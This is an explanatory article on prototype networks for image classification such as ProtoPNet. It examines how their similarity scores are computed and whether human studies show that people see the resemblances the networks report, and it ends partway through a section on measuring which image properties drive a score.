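# When an image classifier's "this looks like that" does not match what people see: similarity in prototype networks

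## What does a prototype network compute when it says that this looks like that?

An image classifier is a program that sorts photographs into a fixed set of categories, such as species of bird or models of car. Most current classifiers are deep neural networks, which learn from labeled examples to turn pixel values into a category through many layers of arithmetic. A person who inspects those layers sees millions of numbers but no reasons for the decision. Some researchers use post hoc methods, which leave the classifier unchanged and fit an explanation to its output afterwards. Others build classifiers whose own computation can serve as the explanation, such as prototype networks.

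A prototype network stores a set of feature vectors, its prototypes, each tied to a patch of a training image. It scores how close the patches of a new image are to these prototypes, computes a weighted sum of the scores for each category, and outputs the category with the highest total. The user then sees patches of the new image beside the training patches they were matched to. *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018; presented at NeurIPS in 2019) introduced ProtoPNet (short for prototypical part network), the prototype network on which researchers have run most of the experiments in this area. On bird photographs, its accuracy was within 3.5 percentage points of that of the same networks without prototypes, and with some architectures it was higher.

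The score measures how close two lists of numbers are, while a person reading the explanation judges by eye how alike two pictures are. These often agree, but a pair of patches can also score high because of hue, texture, contrast or traces of file compression that a person would not name or cannot see. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, called this mismatch a semantic gap. Following a single photograph through ProtoPNet shows where it can arise.

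### From a photograph to a species

Chen and colleagues trained ProtoPNet on CUB-200-2011 (CUB), a set of just under 12,000 photographs of 200 bird species, about half for training and half for testing. They cropped each photograph to the bird, using boxes that come with the dataset, and resized it to 224 × 224 pixels. One of their test photographs shows a red-bellied woodpecker.

The photograph first goes through the backbone, a standard image network (such as VGG-19 or ResNet-34) with two small layers added on top. The output is a 7 × 7 grid of feature vectors. Each vector has 128, 256 or 512 entries, whichever worked best in validation, and the last layer maps every entry to a value between 0 and 1. The space of these vectors is called the latent space. The photograph is 224 × 224 pixels, so each grid position corresponds roughly to a 32 × 32 pixel square. People in the field use "patch"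 for both the square and the vector at that position, which is convenient but causes trouble later.

ProtoPNet holds ten prototypes per species, 2,000 in all, each a vector of the same length as those in the grid. The network computes the squared distance between each prototype and each of the 49 grid vectors by subtracting their corresponding entries, squaring the differences and adding them up. It converts each distance into a similarity score, which rises as the distance falls, and keeps only the highest of the 49 scores for each prototype. The woodpecker photograph is now represented by 2,000 scores, each measuring how close its best-matching patch came to one prototype.

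The last layer multiplies these scores by weights and adds them up for each species. Before training, a prototype's weight is 1 for its own species and −0.5 for all others. A final round of optimization then pushes the negative weights toward zero, because Chen and colleagues did not want the network to classify a bird by what it does not resemble. In their worked example, a prototype from a red-bellied woodpecker's head scored 6.499 and had a weight of 1.180, which contributes 7.669 points. A wing prototype contributed 4.392 × 1.127 = 4.950 points, and a third contributed 3.890 × 1.108 = 4.310. The total for the red-bellied woodpecker was 32.736. For the red-cockaded woodpecker, the best prototype scored only 2.452, and the total was 16.886.

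A standard function called softmax then turns the totals into probabilities. Because softmax exponentiates each total, a lead of about 16 points gives the red-bellied woodpecker more than seven million times the probability of the red-cockaded one.

The main attraction of the design is that all of this arithmetic can be inspected. The pairs of patches are part of the calculation that produced the answer, whereas a post hoc method can only approximate that calculation from outside. But the display shows only some of the prototypes, and the three above supply 16.9 of the 32.7 points, a little over half. *Beyond L2* (Soria, Grastien and colleagues, 2026) computes explanations that provably guarantee a prototype network's prediction, and notes that nobody knows in advance how many prototypes such an explanation must list.

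### The similarity score in numbers

Write d for the squared distance between a patch vector and a prototype. ProtoPNet's similarity score is

log((d + 1) / (d + ε)),

where log is the natural logarithm and ε is a small positive constant that prevents a division by zero when the two vectors coincide. The score is highest at d = 0, falls steadily as d grows, and approaches zero for vectors that lie far apart. It never goes negative.

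The value of ε sets the maximum similarity score. With ε = 0.0001, two identical vectors score log(10,000), or 9.2. *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* (Carmichael, Lohit and colleagues, 2023) uses 0.000001 in its own variant, which raises the maximum to 13.8. The choice hardly matters when d is much larger than ε. At d = 0.0186, for example, the score is about 4 with either value.

The table shows the formula's value at several distances, with ε = 0.0001. The last column omits the square, for a reason explained below.

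| Squared distance d | Score as Chen and colleagues define it | Score with the unsquared distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.2 | 9.2 |
| 0.0014 | 6.5 | 3.3 |
| 0.0186 | 4.0 | 2.1 |
| 0.31 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 128 | 0.01 | 0.08 |

Scores between 4 and 9.2, more than half of the range, correspond to squared distances below 0.0186. That is very small, since the squared distance between two vectors of 128 entries, each between 0 and 1, can be as large as 128. For the score to reach 4, the root-mean-square difference between the two vectors' entries must be about 0.012 or less. The woodpecker's head scored 6.499, which corresponds to a squared distance of about 0.0014 if ε was 0.0001.

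These figures only locate a score within the latent space. Hoffmann and colleagues call a score of 4 or more "empirically very high" based on the scores they plotted for their own networks, and comparing a score with others from the same network is the right way to read it. No formula converts a score into a degree of visible likeness. There is also little reason to expect a 4 from one trained network to mean the same as a 4 from another, since each learns its own latent space.

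Hoffmann and colleagues print the formula with the plain distance instead of the squared one. The original paper squares the distance in both the formula and the text, and Nauta, Jutte and colleagues (2020) describe it the same way in *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition*. *Prototypical Self-Explainable Models Without Re-training* (2023) lists the squared version as ProtoPNet's measure and the unsquared version as a different one. Hoffmann and colleagues also write that they followed the original setup exactly, so the missing square is probably a typo. Both versions give the same best match, because both scores fall as the distance rises and therefore rank the 49 patches in the same order. The scores themselves differ, as the last column shows. A pair that scores 4.0 under the original formula would score 2.1 without the square, which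 matters when converting a published score back into a distance.

Later designs often replace the formula. Soria and colleagues list TesNet and Deformable ProtoPNet among the networks that use cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths. They also list several networks that represent a prototype as a probability distribution instead of a single point. In *Cosine Similarity is Almost All You Need (for Prototypical-Part Models)*, Moffett, Willard and colleagues report that an angular similarity makes ProtoPNet much less sensitive to its training settings. That paper shares two authors with the original ProtoPNet work. With all of these formulas, the score is still a function of what the backbone computed from the pixels.

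### How a vector gets a picture

During most of training, a prototype is just a vector that the training procedure adjusts along with the backbone. It need not equal the features of any photograph, so there is nothing to show a user. An earlier prototype network used a decoder, a second network that generates an image from a vector, to address this, but according to Chen and colleagues the decoder failed to produce realistic images when trained on natural photographs.

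ProtoPNet uses projection, which replaces each prototype with the nearest patch vector from the training images of the same species. CUB has about 30 training photographs per species, so with 49 patches each there are roughly 1,500 candidates. After projection, the prototype equals the features at one position in one real photograph, and the picture that the user sees comes from that photograph.

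Overwriting 2,000 vectors could change the classifier's predictions, and Chen and colleagues prove a condition under which it does not. Assuming, among other things, that the prototypes move only a little and that each counts with weight 1 for its own species and 0 for the rest, projection can lower the correct species' total, or raise a wrong one's, by at most m · log((1 + δ)(2 − δ)). Here m is the number of prototypes per species and δ, a number between 0 and 1, reflects how far the prototypes may move. If the leading species is ahead by at least twice that amount, the prediction stays the same. With ten prototypes per species, the required lead is between 13.9 and 16.2 points, depending on δ, so the woodpecker's lead of 15.9 would be near the threshold. The theorem covers only whether the prediction stays the same, not whether the chosen training patch resembles, to a person, the patches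 that later score high against it.

*This Looks Distinctly Like That* (2026) still uses projection and credits it with making the network transparent. Carmichael and colleagues list several variants that drop the step, usually because it lowers accuracy. In those networks, a prototype does not equal any training patch, so any picture shown beside it is at best a patch with nearby features.

Even after projection, ProtoPNet needs a rule for choosing which pixels to cut out. It runs the source photograph through the network again, enlarges the prototype's 7 × 7 score map to 224 × 224 by interpolation, and draws the smallest rectangle that contains the pixels in the top 5 percent. It enlarges the score map for the user's photograph in the same way to make the heat map laid over it.

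Carmichael and colleagues object to this procedure. The rectangle suggests that the score depends on what lies inside it, but a vector in the grid depends on every pixel in its receptive field, the region of the image that feeds into it through the layers below. For most backbones used with ProtoPNet and its successors, the receptive field covers the whole image, and for VGG-19, the smallest case, it averages about 70 percent. So the vector called a patch may carry information from far outside the piece of the picture also called a patch. Carmichael and colleagues note in an appendix that pixels near the center of a receptive field matter more than those at its edge, so a receptive field of 100 percent shows that distant pixels can influence the vector, not that they do so strongly. But it does mean that the rectangle is a guess about location, added after the score is computed.

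### What the pair of pictures leaves open

Even if the rectangle is in the right place and the vector depends mainly on the pixels within it, the user learns only that two patches scored high together. Nauta and colleagues give the example of a prototype from a white pelican that closely matches a patch in a test photograph of a pelican. The prototype might respond to the white neck, the orange of the beak or the beak's shape, and each of these would produce the same pair of pictures. The difference would show up on another bird, such as one with a beak of that shape in another color.

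The squared distance sums the squared differences between two vectors over all 128 or more entries, which erases the information about which features match. Two vectors can be close because they agree on many features at once, none of which has a name. Tracing the score back to hue or shape takes extra work that the explanation does not include.

People labeled the photographs with species and drew the boxes for cropping. The backbone started from weights pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. No one rated how alike two patches look, and training rewards closeness to prototypes of the right species, whatever feature produces it. When the network's similarity matches human similarity, it is because the features that separate bird species also tend to be features that people notice.

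### The claim of human-like reasoning, and a condition for it

Chen and colleagues claimed that ProtoPNet is accurate and that it reasons in a way "qualitatively similar" to how ornithologists and physicians explain hard classifications to other people. Like the network, a birder identifying a clay-colored sparrow singles out parts such as the head and wing bars, matches them to typical examples she remembers and combines the evidence.

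As a description of the form of the network's reasoning, "this looks like that" holds up well. Chen and colleagues said they were looking at the network's reasoning process, not trying to quantify how interpretable its individual units are. But they also argue that a high score means some patch lies very close to the prototype in latent space, and that the image therefore contains a patch with a similar concept to the one the prototype represents. The first claim follows from the formula. The second is an empirical claim about the backbone, which they supported by inspection. The patches nearest to one prototype were all heads of black-footed albatrosses, those nearest to another were all yellow stripes on the wings of golden-winged warblers, and they report that this pattern generally holds. This is decent evidence that prototypes attach to consistent parts of birds, but it comes from ordinary,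 clean photographs and does not establish which property of the albatross's head the network uses.

Hoffmann and colleagues argue that ProtoPNet's reasoning is interpretable only if two image patches look similar to the network exactly when they look similar to a human. They call this Equivalence 1, though "two-way condition" is a plainer name. For the network, looking similar can only mean getting a high score.

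Their derivation begins with a definition of interpretability from earlier work: a system must produce descriptions that are simple enough for a person to understand, in a vocabulary meaningful to that person. They add that the description must be credible, meaning that it matches the model's internal reasoning. They then consider the ProtoPNet user, who looks at a prototype's picture and the matching patch of the new image. People also explain their judgments to one another by pointing at resemblances, but this works only if the listener finds the two things similar for the same reasons as the speaker. If I tell you that a stranger looks like your uncle, and I am thinking of his walk while you compare their faces, you may agree with me without learning anything about my judgment.

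Hoffmann and colleagues argue that the same holds between a person and a network. If the two judge similarity for different reasons, the user could learn the network's reasons only by interpreting its latent vectors. Those vectors are the output of a deep convolutional network, which the prototypes were supposed to spare the user from having to interpret. So a displayed resemblance informs the user only when the person and the network match patches for the same reasons, and Hoffmann and colleagues conclude that the two-way condition has to hold.

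The argument depends on a person and a network judging similarity for the same reasons, but the two-way condition requires only that they reach the same verdicts. If they judge by the same features, they will agree about which patches are alike, at least if they draw the line in the same place. But they could also agree while using different features. For example, in a set of bird photographs where every orange beak is also long, a network that responds to color and a person who attends to shape could agree on every pair. Failing the two-way condition is therefore strong evidence against shared reasons, but a network could pass it on all the available photographs and still mislead its users about what it responds to.

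Testing the condition also requires a cutoff, because similarity scores are continuous and perceived similarity presumably is too. If a pair of patches scores high but looks different to people, the first half of the condition fails, and the user sees a baffling explanation. If people cannot tell two patches apart but the patches get very different scores, the second half fails. The user may not notice this failure, because each explanation can look sensible on its own.

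## Do people see the resemblance that the network reports?

Testing the two-way condition requires showing people the matched patches and asking how alike they look. Researchers rarely do this. *This looks like what?* (Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 53 papers on prototype networks, counted 45 that propose methods and only three that analyze existing ones. Most of the human evidence comes from two studies. In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) collected ratings and correlated them with the network's scores, which needs no cutoff between "similar" and "not similar". In *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023) asked people to accept or reject matches, so each participant set their own cutoff.

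### Ratings against scores

Kim and colleagues designed tasks for comparing different kinds of visual explanation and tried them on four methods. Two of the methods, a ProtoPNet from Hoffmann and colleagues and ProtoTree, were prototype networks trained on CUB. ProtoTree arranges its prototypes in a decision tree. At each node, it scores how strongly one prototype is present in the photograph, and the score determines which branch it follows.

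Each study had 50 participants from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, with five for each of ten sets of images. They saw a bird photograph with several prototypes and the region matched to each, and they rated every match from 1 (not similar) to 4 (similar). According to the supplementary material for *HIVE*, the researchers removed ProtoPNet's similarity scores, weights and heat maps from the display. They also shuffled the matches, which ProtoPNet normally lists from the highest score to the lowest, so participants had only the pictures to judge from.

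For ProtoTree, the correlation between people's ratings and the network's scores was 0.06, where 1 would mean perfect agreement and 0 no linear relationship. For ProtoPNet, Kim and colleagues ranked the prototypes by average rating and by score. The correlation between the two rankings was −0.25 when participants had to pick the right species from four candidates, and −0.52 when they had to say how much they trusted a single prediction. Neither of these two correlations differs significantly from zero.

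The ProtoPNet figures are weaker evidence than they look. Their p-values, 0.49 and 0.12, are what correlations of this size produce with ten data points, probably the ten ranks that a species' prototypes can take. With ten points, a rank correlation must reach about 0.65 to be significant at the 5 percent level, so the study could easily have failed to detect a moderate agreement between people and the network. ProtoTree's 0.06 is probably more informative. A path through the tree normally includes both prototypes that the network scored as absent and ones it scored as present, so the scores should vary widely, and a shared sense of similarity should have been detectable.

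In the same data, people and ProtoPNet also seem to agree to some extent about which species' prototypes fit a photograph, though not about which of those prototypes fit best. In the four-candidate task, participants chose the right species 54.5 percent of the time, against 25 percent for guessing. ProtoPNet had classified all of these photographs correctly, so the right species was also the network's choice. Participants rated the prototypes of the species they picked 2.9 on average, and the others 2.1. The agreement about species may not come from the patches, since participants could see the photographs the prototypes came from and may have compared whole birds.

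Elhadri and colleagues illustrate the gap with a ProtoTree explanation that they credit to Kim and colleagues. The network's scores run from 0.960 to 0.993, close to the maximum of 1, for prototypes that may look unrelated to the matched parts of the bird. Kim and colleagues report no ratings for those particular matches, and their participants never saw ProtoTree's scores. The example shows what a high-scoring mismatch could look like, but unlike the 0.06, it is not a measurement.

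Kim and colleagues did not require participants to know anything about birds, and most participants had little background in machine learning. An ornithologist might see a shared wing bar where a layperson sees two brown smudges, or might reject a match that a layperson would accept. Kim and colleagues list the lack of experts as a limitation of their study.

### Objections to the ratings, and a different design

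Davoodi and colleagues object that this study covers only two networks and one dataset, which is indeed a narrow base. They also argue that fine-grained ratings are unreliable when people disagree about what each option means. One person's "somewhat similar" may be another's "somewhat not similar". Such noise pulls any correlation toward zero, so part of the measured gap may come from the rating scale. The ratings cannot be all noise, though, because they corresponded to the species that participants chose.

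They further object that the rectangles ProtoPNet and ProtoTree draw can cover much more than the region with the high score. This matters for anyone who wants to know what the network matched, but ProtoPNet's users see the same rectangles, so the ratings do describe what they see. Another objection is that Kim and colleagues judged prototypes by species labels although nothing indicated that the participants could tell 200 species apart. This applies to the participants' choices of species, not to their similarity ratings.

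Hiding the scores seems right when participants are judging similarity, even though, as Davoodi and colleagues say, it departs from how the network reaches its decision. A participant who can see the network's score next to a match is no longer giving an independent opinion about it.

For their own study, Davoodi and colleagues trained six prototype networks with the same backbone architecture, ResNet-18:

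- ProtoPNet and ProtoTree;
- Deformable ProtoPNet, whose prototypes consist of pieces that can shift position;
- SPARROW, which adds training terms meant to keep prototypes distinct and narrow in scope;
- TesNet, which pushes the prototypes of one class to be orthogonal to each other, so that they capture different things;
- ProtoPool, in which classes share prototypes from a common pool.

As a baseline, the study also included ACE, which cuts images into segments and groups them by a trained classifier's features. ACE does not classify anything, so two patches from the same group served as the prototype and its match. The images came from CUB, a set of 196 car models, and seven ImageNet classes of cats, dogs, foxes and wolves.

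Mechanical Turk workers had to answer all seven qualifying questions correctly to take part, and two of every ten later questions were checks with a known answer. Instead of using rectangles, the researchers outlined the area where the heat map exceeded 70 percent. This is an improvement, although Carmichael and colleagues' objection to the rectangles also applies to the outline.

Each similarity question showed two matches, produced by different methods. In the comparative version, participants chose the match whose two marked regions were conceptually closer. In the absolute version, they could also answer "Both" or "None". In a separate experiment, participants saw prototypes without matches and judged whether the marked patch contained only identifying parts of the subject. The table gives the results in percent. Its last column comes from an experiment, described below, in which people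 guessed the network's decision.

| Method | Prototype accepted on its own | Match preferred to another method's | Match accepted, with "Both" and "None" allowed | Decisions guessed correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TesNet | 95.18 | 71.88 | 42.98 | 92.86 |
| ProtoPNet | 65.50 | 64.47 | 40.41 | 96.01 |
| SPARROW | 51.79 | 43.89 | 36.74 | 85.40 |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 60.26 | 46.12 | 35.03 | 89.92 |
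| ProtoTree | 89.56 | 51.93 | 34.97 | not tested |
| ProtoPool | 61.11 | 48.25 | 31.71 | 48.77 |
| ACE | 53.25 | 22.63 | 30.56 | not tested |

In the comparative version, which had 1,156 comparisons, TesNet won 72 percent of those it appeared in but came out even with ProtoPNet when the two were compared directly. In the absolute version, which had 1,984 comparisons, people accepted fewer than half of the matches for every method. TesNet led ProtoPNet by 2.6 percentage points, a gap small enough to be due to chance with roughly 570 appearances each. The four methods in the middle also changed places between the two versions, so the ranking of methods is much less certain than the finding that acceptance was low overall.

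### What "Both" and "None" measure

The acceptance rate is how often people chose a match, either alone or as part of "Both". If people had always chosen exactly one of the two matches, the average rate would have been 50 percent. The average over the seven methods is about 36 percent, so "None" was more common than "Both" by roughly 28 percentage points. In more than a quarter of the comparisons, then, people saw no similarity in either match.

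The 42.98 percent figure could still overstate or understate the share of TesNet's matches that look similar. The instructions told participants to select the closer match, but also to answer "Both" if both were similar. Someone who found both similar could reasonably have picked only the closer one, which lowers the other's rate. Someone who found both poor could have picked the better one, which raises its rate. The published percentages do not separate these cases. Davoodi and colleagues have released the anonymized responses, so another researcher could count how often each answer occurred.

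People were asked to judge each match on its own, but they always saw a second match beside it, which may also have influenced their answers. They accepted TesNet's matches 53 percent of the time when the alternative came from ProtoTree and 31 percent when it came from SPARROW. With about 95 comparisons per pairing, some of that difference is chance, but probably not all of it. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (2026) cites an old finding by the psychologist Amos Tversky that similarity judgments depend on context and can even change with the order of comparison.

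The word "conceptually" also set a looser standard than looking alike. The instructions gave a face and a pair of paws as an example of regions that are far apart, so a participant who followed them would accept a match between a grey wing and a brown wing, because both are wings. People still rejected most of the matches, even by this standard. But it also means that the experiment cannot detect a network that matches wings to wings because of some texture that nobody notices.

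### Testing the most important prototypes

For each photograph, Davoodi and colleagues showed only the prototypes that mattered most to its classification, reasoning that the others had little influence on the decision and were more likely to be missing from the photograph. This is sensible for a study of explanations, since users would look at these matches first. It also favors the networks, because a prototype contributes more when its score is higher, so the sample leans toward matches that each network scored as close. The acceptance rate for an average prototype would presumably be even lower.

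However, a sample of strong matches contains few patches that look alike to a person but score low, so the experiment tests only one half of the two-way condition. The sample also covers too narrow a range of scores to show whether acceptance rises with the score.

The study also did not measure how often the same workers would accept matches picked by a person, such as two photographs of the same woodpecker's head. The networks' 43 percent is dismal if workers would have accepted 95 percent of those matches, but less bad if the task was so confusing that they would have accepted only 70 percent. ACE comes closest to a reference point, and people accepted 30.56 percent of its matches, but it is also an automatic method and may have the same problem.

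### Clear prototypes, unconvincing matches

People accepted 95.18 percent of TesNet's prototypes when they saw them alone, but 42.98 percent of the matches it made between prototypes and images. ProtoTree's rate fell similarly, from 89.56 to 34.97 percent. The rates for prototypes and matches come from different questions and different samples, so the size of the drop is not exact, but it is too large to be due to those differences alone.

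A prototype can be clear to people even if the network matches it to patches that look different, because its clarity depends only on the picture it came from. If the marked patch covers a cat's face, people will say that it identifies the cat, but the network may not find a cat's face in the next photograph. ProtoPNet compares the prototype with 49 patches of that photograph and uses the highest score, so it always has a best match, even if the cat's face isn't visible.

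Classification also doesn't require a good match. Davoodi and colleagues point out that prototype networks are discriminative models, which only have to tell the classes apart. Suppose a photograph's best patch lies at a squared distance of 0.6 from the right class's only prototype, and the best match to any other class's prototype lies at 0.9. ProtoPNet's formula gives scores of about 0.98 and 0.75, so with equal weights the network picks the right class. Yet both scores are far below the 4 that Hoffmann and colleagues call very high, and a person may see no resemblance in either match.

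In an extreme case found while preparing the experiments, TesNet reached about 88 percent accuracy on the seven ImageNet classes with a single prototype per class, even though the matched regions had very little similarity to the prototypes. Such a network may label a photograph a fox only because the photograph is closer to the fox prototype than to the other six. Users tend to assume that it does so because part of the photograph resembles a stored piece of fox.

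### Guessing the decision

In the last experiment, participants saw a photograph and the ten prototypes that scored highest on it. Each prototype was shown with the region matched to it, its class number, and a relative confidence, with the top prototype set to 100 percent. Participants then guessed which class the network had chosen. They were right 96.01 percent of the time for ProtoPNet and 48.77 percent for ProtoPool. Davoodi and colleagues had kept only photographs for which the ten prototypes alone led to the same decision as the full set, a condition that only 12 percent of ProtoPool's decisions met.

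The information on the screen can explain why these figures are higher than the acceptance rate of 40 percent. The instructions explained that the AI picks a class by how similar and how frequent its prototypes are, and participants could see both the class numbers and the confidences. They could have answered by tallying these without looking at a single patch, so a high rate shows that people can follow the arithmetic, whether or not they see any resemblance. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, where people had to choose a species from the pictures without any scores, the comparable figure for ProtoPNet was 54.5 percent. The tasks differ in other ways too, but a difference that large suggests that the displayed numbers account for much of the higher rate.

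### Rating studies from 2025 and 2026

In most of the more recent human studies, researchers are evaluating a new method of their own, such as LucidPPN, a network that separates color from shape and texture. The samples are still small. *Personalized Interpretability* (2025), which lets users adjust a network's prototypes, had 54 participants, 18 for each dataset. *ProDG* (2026) generates pictures of prototypes instead of taking them from training photographs. Its participants rated the visual similarity between a generated prototype and the input image from 1 to 5, for three images from ImageNet and three from CUB. The objection to the four-point scale applies here too, and the ratings measure resemblance to a generated picture, not to the training patch that a ProtoPNet stores.

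*DisParQ* (2026), which extracts part concepts from large pretrained vision models, tested whether people could find a prototype's concept in a new image. Participants saw several image patches that represent one prototype, then picked which of four lettered regions in a new image showed the same concept. The correct answer was the region where the model had located the prototype. Each participant answered 21 of these questions and 21 others that used a rating scale to ask how consistent a prototype's patches were with each other. The survey had three versions, each covering different prototypes and given to 40 participants.

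This test measures whether a person and a model make the same match, which is close to the two-way condition, and a guess would be right one time in four. But a person can pass it without using the feature the model used. If only one of the four regions contains a head, anyone who recognizes the prototype as a head will find it, even if the model located it by the color of the feathers. To detect this, at least one of the wrong regions would have to show a head with feathers of a different color.

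### Automatic stand-ins for human judgment

Human studies take time and money, so some researchers compute perceived similarity instead. *Engram Memory Network* (Kim and Ha, 2026) does this for a network whose prototypes are whole training images, and compares it with ProtoPNet and three later designs. On both measures it uses, a lower value means a closer resemblance.

LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) runs both images through a network trained to classify photographs. It then sums the squared differences between their features at several layers, using weights fitted to human judgments. DISTS (deep image structure and texture similarity) also uses the features of a pretrained network, but compares summary statistics of each feature map, so two patches of the same lawn can score as similar even if no blades of grass line up.

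Both measures may partly reflect human perception, because their weights were fitted to people's answers. But the weights only set how much each existing feature counts, and the features come from the same kind of network as a ProtoPNet backbone. If such networks respond to a texture that people overlook, LPIPS may rate two patches as similar for the same reason the prototype network did, and its agreement would be weak evidence that people see the resemblance. The human answers behind LPIPS also concerned distorted versions of the same patch, such as blurred or noisy copies, which is a different task from judging whether the heads of two different birds look alike.

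A related result on heat maps gives reason for caution. The supplementary material for *HIVE* reports a near-zero correlation between three automatic measures of heat maps, which check how well a map covers the object, and people's confidence in the predictions that the maps explained.

Kim and Ha report that their network improves visual similarity by 17.06 percent on average over ProtoPFormer, the strongest competitor. Most of the gain comes from handwritten digits, where LPIPS for the top prototype fell from 0.306 to 0.170, and from photographs of skin lesions, where it fell from 0.540 to 0.350. On the bird photographs in CUB, it fell from 0.677 to 0.644, about 5 percent, and DISTS improved by about as much. No one has shown that a person would notice a difference of that size between two bird photographs. Kim and Ha call the measures imperfect proxies, say that human judgments would be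 ideal, and list the lack of a human study as a limitation.

Their figures for ProtoPNet deserve particular caution because the version they trained classified only 22.43 percent of the CUB test photographs correctly, whereas the one Kim and colleagues showed to people reached 79.9 percent. A network that gets most birds wrong has probably learned poor prototypes, so its LPIPS of 0.679 does not reliably show how closely a properly trained ProtoPNet's matches would resemble each other, even by this measure.

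## How can one tell whether color, texture, shape or contrast produced the score?

The people who rejected matches in these studies could tell that two patches looked different, but not what the network had responded to instead. Looking more closely does not help, because each patch contains color, texture and shape together. To separate them, one can weaken a single property of the photograph, such as its color, run the photograph through the network again, and check how far the similarity score falls. A large drop means that the score depended on that property.

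Nauta and colleagues turned this idea into a method and tried it on a ProtoPNet. They revised the work considerably in March 2021 and presented it that September at a workshop of ECML PKDD, a European machine learning conference. One result differs between the two versions, which suggests that the method depends on its settings.

### Five properties, five edits

The list of properties comes mostly from data visualization research on how marks on a page can differ, such as in position, size, angle, hue, saturation and shape. Nauta and colleagues dropped motion, since photographs do not move, and included curvature in shape. They replaced brightness with contrast, because people recognize objects at very different light levels but need contrast to see edges. They added texture, which neuroscientists consider important for recognizing things in the natural world.

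They left out position, size and angle, arguing that pooling and varied training images make convolutional networks insensitive to these. This is the weakest step in the selection, because their own introduction cites research suggesting that image classifiers may not tolerate changes in position, size and pose that people handle easily. If a prototype responds to a beak only at a certain size and angle, none of the five edits would reveal that dependence.

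The table describes each edit and its side effects. Nauta and colleagues mention that denoising can affect shape. The other side effects follow from how the edits work.

| Property | What the edit does to the photograph | What else it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Hue | Shifts every color along the color wheel, so a blue bird may turn yellow | Nothing in white, gray or black areas, which have no hue to shift |
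| Saturation | Blends the photograph with a grayscale copy of itself, so colors turn paler | Leaves less hue for the network to use |
| Contrast | Blends the photograph with a single uniform gray | Makes edges and fine texture fainter and colors paler |
| Shape | Warps the photograph along a sine wave, so straight edges become wavy | Bends fine texture too |
| Texture | Applies non-local means denoising, which smooths fine detail and keeps larger outlines | Can blur small shapes |

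Nauta and colleagues introduced the sine wave in the revision. In the first version, they cut the photograph into 25 horizontal stripes and shifted the upper part of each stripe 5 to 10 pixels left or right. This broke up local shapes but left the bird as a whole recognizable.

All five edits apply to the whole photograph. Editing by hand, as psychologists often do for their experiments, would allow more careful changes, but the method needs five altered copies of each of nearly 12,000 photographs.

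### Making the edits equally strong

How important a feature appears can depend on the strength of the edit. Contrast would look important for every prototype if the edit turned every photograph black, and texture would always look irrelevant if the denoising filter were too weak to remove any detail from the feathers.

In the first version, Nauta and colleagues checked the strengths of the edits afterward. The median importance score was close to zero for all five properties, which they took as confirmation that the edits were about equally strong. This is poor evidence, because an edit that changes nothing also gives a median of zero.

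The revision uses a better criterion for the strength of each edit. It chooses the strength so that the mean distance in latent space between the network's features for the original and edited photographs is 0.0002. This value has no meaning outside that network's latent space, but it puts all five edits on a common scale, so a large drop in one prototype's score no longer simply reflects an overly strong edit.

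Edits of equal average strength can affect a given prototype's score very differently, because the effect depends on the direction in which each edit moves the patch's vector. If weakening hue moves the vector directly away from the prototype, the score falls. If it moves the vector sideways, the distance hardly changes. An edit can also move the vector toward the prototype, which raises the score.

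This way of tuning cancels out the network's overall sensitivity to each property. If a network barely responds to hue but is very sensitive to texture, the hue edit must be drastic to move the features by 0.0002, while a slight smoothing is enough for texture. Importance scores can therefore show that one prototype depends on hue more than another does, but not that the network as a whole relies on texture more than on hue. That kind of comparison is needed to test the common claim that image networks favor texture where people favor shape.

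### The local importance score

ProtoPNet keeps only the patch that best matches a prototype, and an edit may change which patch that is. If the best match to a wing prototype moved from the wing to the tail, the change in score would mix the effect of the edit with the effect of comparing a different part of the bird. Nauta and colleagues avoid this by finding the best-matching patch in the original photograph and scoring the same position in the edited one.

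Write g for the original similarity score and ĝ for the score at the same position after the edit. The local importance score of that property, for one prototype and one photograph, is

local importance = g − ĝ.

Suppose a patch scores 4.0, and the same patch scores 2.5 after the photograph's hue is weakened. The local importance of hue is the difference, 1.5. If another patch of the edited photograph now scores 3.2, the network would use that patch instead, and the score that enters its decision would fall by only 0.8. The local importance score therefore measures how much a particular match depends on a property. It is at least as large as the drop in the score the network uses, and often larger.

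When a match is good, so that the squared distance d is small but still well above ε, ProtoPNet's score is approximately −log(d). The drop in score after an edit is therefore approximately the logarithm of the factor by which the edit increased d. A local importance of 0.7 means that the edit roughly doubled d, and 1.5 means that it multiplied d by four or five.

The same shift in latent space changes the similarity score much more in a close match than in a distant one. If an edit raises d by 0.02, the similarity score of a patch that started at d = 0.0186 drops from 4.0 to 3.3, while that of a patch that started at d = 1 drops by only 0.01. Local scores for different properties of the same match start from the same d, so they are comparable, at least if the edits are equally strong. But a hue score of 0.7 on one photograph and 0.1 on another may only mean that the first patch started closer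 to the prototype.

Even when the position is held fixed, the vector for a patch can depend on the whole photograph, as Carmichael and colleagues pointed out, and these edits alter all of it. If the score of a head prototype falls when the colors shift, the cause could be the color of the head, the breast or the leaves behind the bird. Editing only the pixels inside the displayed rectangle, and then only those outside it, would show how much each region contributes.

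### The global score and its weights

With 2,000 prototypes and five properties, a single photograph produces 10,000 local importance scores. These can explain one surprising match, but there are too many to give a person an overview of the whole network. Nauta and colleagues therefore also compute a global importance score, which describes a prototype in general, by averaging the local scores over all 5,994 training photographs. This score is available before the network is given any new image.

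The first version used a plain average of the score changes across the training photographs. Most of these photographs show other species and contain nothing that resembles the prototype, so weakening their hue hardly changes their scores. Thousands of such photographs pull the average toward zero.

The revision weights each photograph by its original similarity score:

global importance = Σ (g × local importance) / Σ g,

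where Σ means adding up over all training photographs. Take two photographs. The prototype matches one of them well, with a similarity of 4 and a local importance of 1.5. It barely matches the other, with a similarity of 0.1 and a local importance of 0. The plain average is 0.75. The weighted average is (4 × 1.5 + 0.1 × 0) / (4 + 0.1) = 1.46, close to what the only real match showed.

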